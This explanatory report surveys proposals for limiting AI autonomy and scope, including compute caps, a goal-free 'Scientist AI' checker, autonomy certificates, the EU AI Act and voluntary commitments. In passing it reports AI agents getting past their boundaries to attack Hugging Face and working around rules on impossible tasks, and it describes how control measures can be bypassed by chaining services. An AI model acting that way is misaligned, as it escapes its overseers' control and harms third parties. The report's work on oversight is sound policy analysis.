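Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow AI systems to have any two of three properties (high autonomy, great breadth and superhuman intelligence), but not all three. He argues that a system with all three could replace people entirely and that nobody could control it. A system that lacks one of them is more manageable. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a personal assistant can be broad and autonomous but not very capable, and a system that only answers questions can be broad and highly intelligent but takes no action.

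He would enforce the distinction partly through strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if nobody proves they were careless. Developers who showed that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable could stay under the ordinary rules, which require victims to prove fault.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and victims could prove fault in a tenth of such cases. The developer's expected cost is $1 million a year under ordinary liability and $10 million under strict liability. If letting the agent act without approval earns an extra $5 million a year, only strict liability makes that unprofitable. But a company worth $1 billion can't pay $10 billion, so its expected cost under strict liability is only $1 million, and liability no longer deters it from risking the largest disasters. Aguirre accepts that liability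 is unsuitable for large-scale risk, and also proposes licensing, personal liability for executives and caps on computing power.

The caps would limit a model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total and 10²⁰ per second while it runs. Regulators could enforce them through the few companies that make advanced AI chips. The strictness of the second cap depends on how a model works. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text at human speed, so the cap would allow at least 10,000 times human speed. But he estimates that OpenAI's o3 used about 10²⁰ operations per second to match people's pace on abstract puzzles.

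Better algorithms would also weaken the caps. Aguirre cites research on image recognition in which the computing needed for a given result fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same rate held for leading AI models, a system that needs ten times the permitted total today would fit under the cap in about two and a half years.

### A system without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a system's knowledge broad but removing its goals. It argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act, so removing any one of these prevents most of the risk of losing control.

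The proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and almost no means to act. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would weigh every plausible theory and answer questions with probabilities. The system would not carry aims over from one question to the next.

The Scientist AI could also check agents' proposed actions. Suppose an office agent proposes deleting a folder, and the manager's instruction has two equally plausible readings. On one reading the deletion is harmless, while on the other it has a 20% chance of destroying records the firm needs. A checker that assumed the first reading would report no risk, but the Scientist AI would average the two and report 10%. If the office blocked any action with a risk above 1%, the deletion would not go ahead.

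So far this is a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the methods they want to build on have worked only with short theories in particular fields. In the short term, they would adapt an existing language model as the checker. They also say a checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which would make it more expensive than the small monitors many companies prefer.

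They worry less about narrow agents. They argue that a driving system with limited knowledge and no actions beyond driving may be safe enough to run, though narrow systems could still collude.

### What counts as full autonomy?

Two papers oppose fully autonomous AI but define it differently. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program just displays the model's answer. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides whether to continue. The paper opposes the highest level, where the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance.

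They reached that conclusion by considering how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and equity. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient, but it also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

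The review draws on research, surveys and product descriptions rather than measured failure rates, so it identifies plausible ways autonomy could increase risk but can't show how large the increase is.

Their distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous agents also depends on whether the limits hold. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, usually inside some boundary. OpenAI's agents got past their boundaries to attack Hugging Face. A developer can therefore design a semi-autonomous agent and end up with a fully autonomous one.

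*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy as the ability to develop new objectives without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes unrestricted code to reach a goal its user chose would not be fully autonomous under this definition, but it would be under that of Mitchell and colleagues.

Seven of their twelve arguments concern misaligned values, such as reward hacking and attempts to get around human control. They also answer six counterarguments. One is that developers should simply build friendly AI. They reply that most developers already try to, but that their method, training on human feedback, can itself encourage reward hacking. Another is that no AI could rationally change its final goal. They reply that reconsidering one's goals is a mark of intelligence.

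Adewumi and colleagues also cite the OECD's count of AI incidents, which rose from under 100 to more than 600 after early 2023. This is weak evidence about autonomy, because AI use and news coverage of AI also grew rapidly. They leave developers to decide what responsible oversight means in each field, so a company whose staff approve everything without reading it could claim to provide it.

### Certificates for autonomy

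*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a way to verify how independently an agent works. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of its agent and evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy (an "autonomy case"). This body, which could be a government institute, a charity or a company, would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, it would receive a digital certificate that other developers and agents could read.

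The certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and setting. For example, an office agent might be certified for level 3, at which it consults its user regularly. If the office then connected it to the payment system, the developer would have to renew the certificate. Requiring renewal would catch changes that make an agent riskier without changing its model, but it would also create a lot of work. If 30 widely used agents each changed their model or tools once a month, the certifying bodies would handle 360 renewals a year.

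A certificate could also make a small difference in risk look large. Feng, McDonald and Zhang give the example of an agent that can earn money on its own and another that needs one simple approval to do the same. The second has a lower level of autonomy but may be about as risky. They think full autonomy might be justified in a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

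### Usefulness, competition and joined-up parts

Drexler thought there was little practical reason to build general agents, because services could deliver the same value. Customers' behaviour since then suggests otherwise. Experienced users of Claude Code, for example, let it act without approval more often than new users do. Separate services are also slower if people have to connect them. If each handover waits 15 minutes for a person, 20 handovers add five hours to a job. Aguirre concedes that giving up general agents would delay some benefits, including cures for diseases. He considers the delay worthwhile because humanity could still build such agents later, but might not be able to take them back once built.

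Competition makes voluntary restraint difficult. Suppose two firms sell office agents that ask for approval, and each earns $10 million. If one removes the approvals, it earns $14 million and its rival earns $4 million. If both remove them, accidents and lost trust leave each with $8 million. Each firm earns more by removing approvals whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept them. A fine of more than $4 million for removing approvals would reverse the incentive if it applied to both firms. Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about companies and countries, and conclude that only global coordination can solve the problem.

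Bounded parts can also be combined into a general agent. Suppose an office buys one service that reads letters, one that plans the next step and one that makes payments. A short program that passes work from each service to the next in a loop turns them into an agent that handles letters and money by itself.

The researchers who propose these limits recognise the difficulty. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and expects somebody to build general agents unless others prevent it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do next, carry out each answer with other software and report back the results. They would use another copy of it to refuse dangerous requests, but say laws and treaties must also support technical measures. Aguirre notes that pushing one of his three properties very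 far tends to increase the others.

A rule about individual models will therefore not cover many of the systems that people assemble from them. Limits are more likely to work if they also apply to whoever connects the parts and gives them permissions. Aguirre's liability rule partly does this by making everyone involved in producing a dangerous system jointly responsible for its harm.

### How the EU AI Act counts scope and autonomy

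The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. These developers must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII.

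| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks the model can do without more training, and its ability to learn new ones | Scope |
| Types of input and output, such as text and images | Scope |
| Number of business users and registered end users | Scope |
| Level of autonomy and scalability | Autonomy, and how far use can grow |
| Tools the model can use | Scope and autonomy |
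| Parameters, training data and computing power | Size |

Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Annex gives no formula for combining the criteria, and *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission's guidance on agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

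The criteria matter most for models below the computing threshold, since the Act already presumes that larger ones carry systemic risk. For example, a small, cheap model might run agents at 20,000 European firms. Its training would use too little computing to trigger the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it because of its number of users, its tools and its autonomy. Designation would add duties for the provider but would not limit the model's users, tools or autonomy.

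The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers a year later. The rules are less clear about models that a developer uses only internally, such as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, because the Act mainly covers what companies put on the EU market.

### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

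Article 14 deals with autonomy more directly, but only in systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to suit the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
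- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- bring the system to a safe stop.

When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

A level 5 agent, whose user can only read logs and switch it off, would probably not comply with Article 14 because the user can't override individual decisions. A level 4 agent could comply. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A company could therefore provide the required controls and its overseers could still miss most errors, as many reviewers in experiments have done.

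The Act also controls scope by regulating how a system is used. An agent that answers customers' letters is not normally high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it is also used to rank job applicants. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

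Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's highest court applied this to automated credit scores that lenders relied on heavily. Having a person formally make the final decision therefore does not always avoid the restriction.

### The code of practice on loss of control

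The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models meet their duties under the AI Act. It lists four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. Developers that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

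Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Voluntary commitments

In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. To implement it, they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could find that an agent has too much freedom, but the accord is voluntary.

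Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's agents worked around the rules when they faced impossible tasks. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

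In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

None of these laws or commitments sets a general limit on how many tasks one system may do or how autonomous it may be.

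| Instrument | Scope | Autonomy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Counts tasks and users | Counts autonomy and tools | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies only to high-risk uses | Requires effective human oversight | Starts in December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Covers the most capable general-purpose models | Covers loss of human control | In use, voluntary |
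| White House accord | No direct limit | No direct limit | Voluntary, first deadline 31 December |
| Microsoft's draft code | No direct limit | Puts human control first | Draft |
| Manchester Compact | No direct limit | Would call for human oversight | Proposal |
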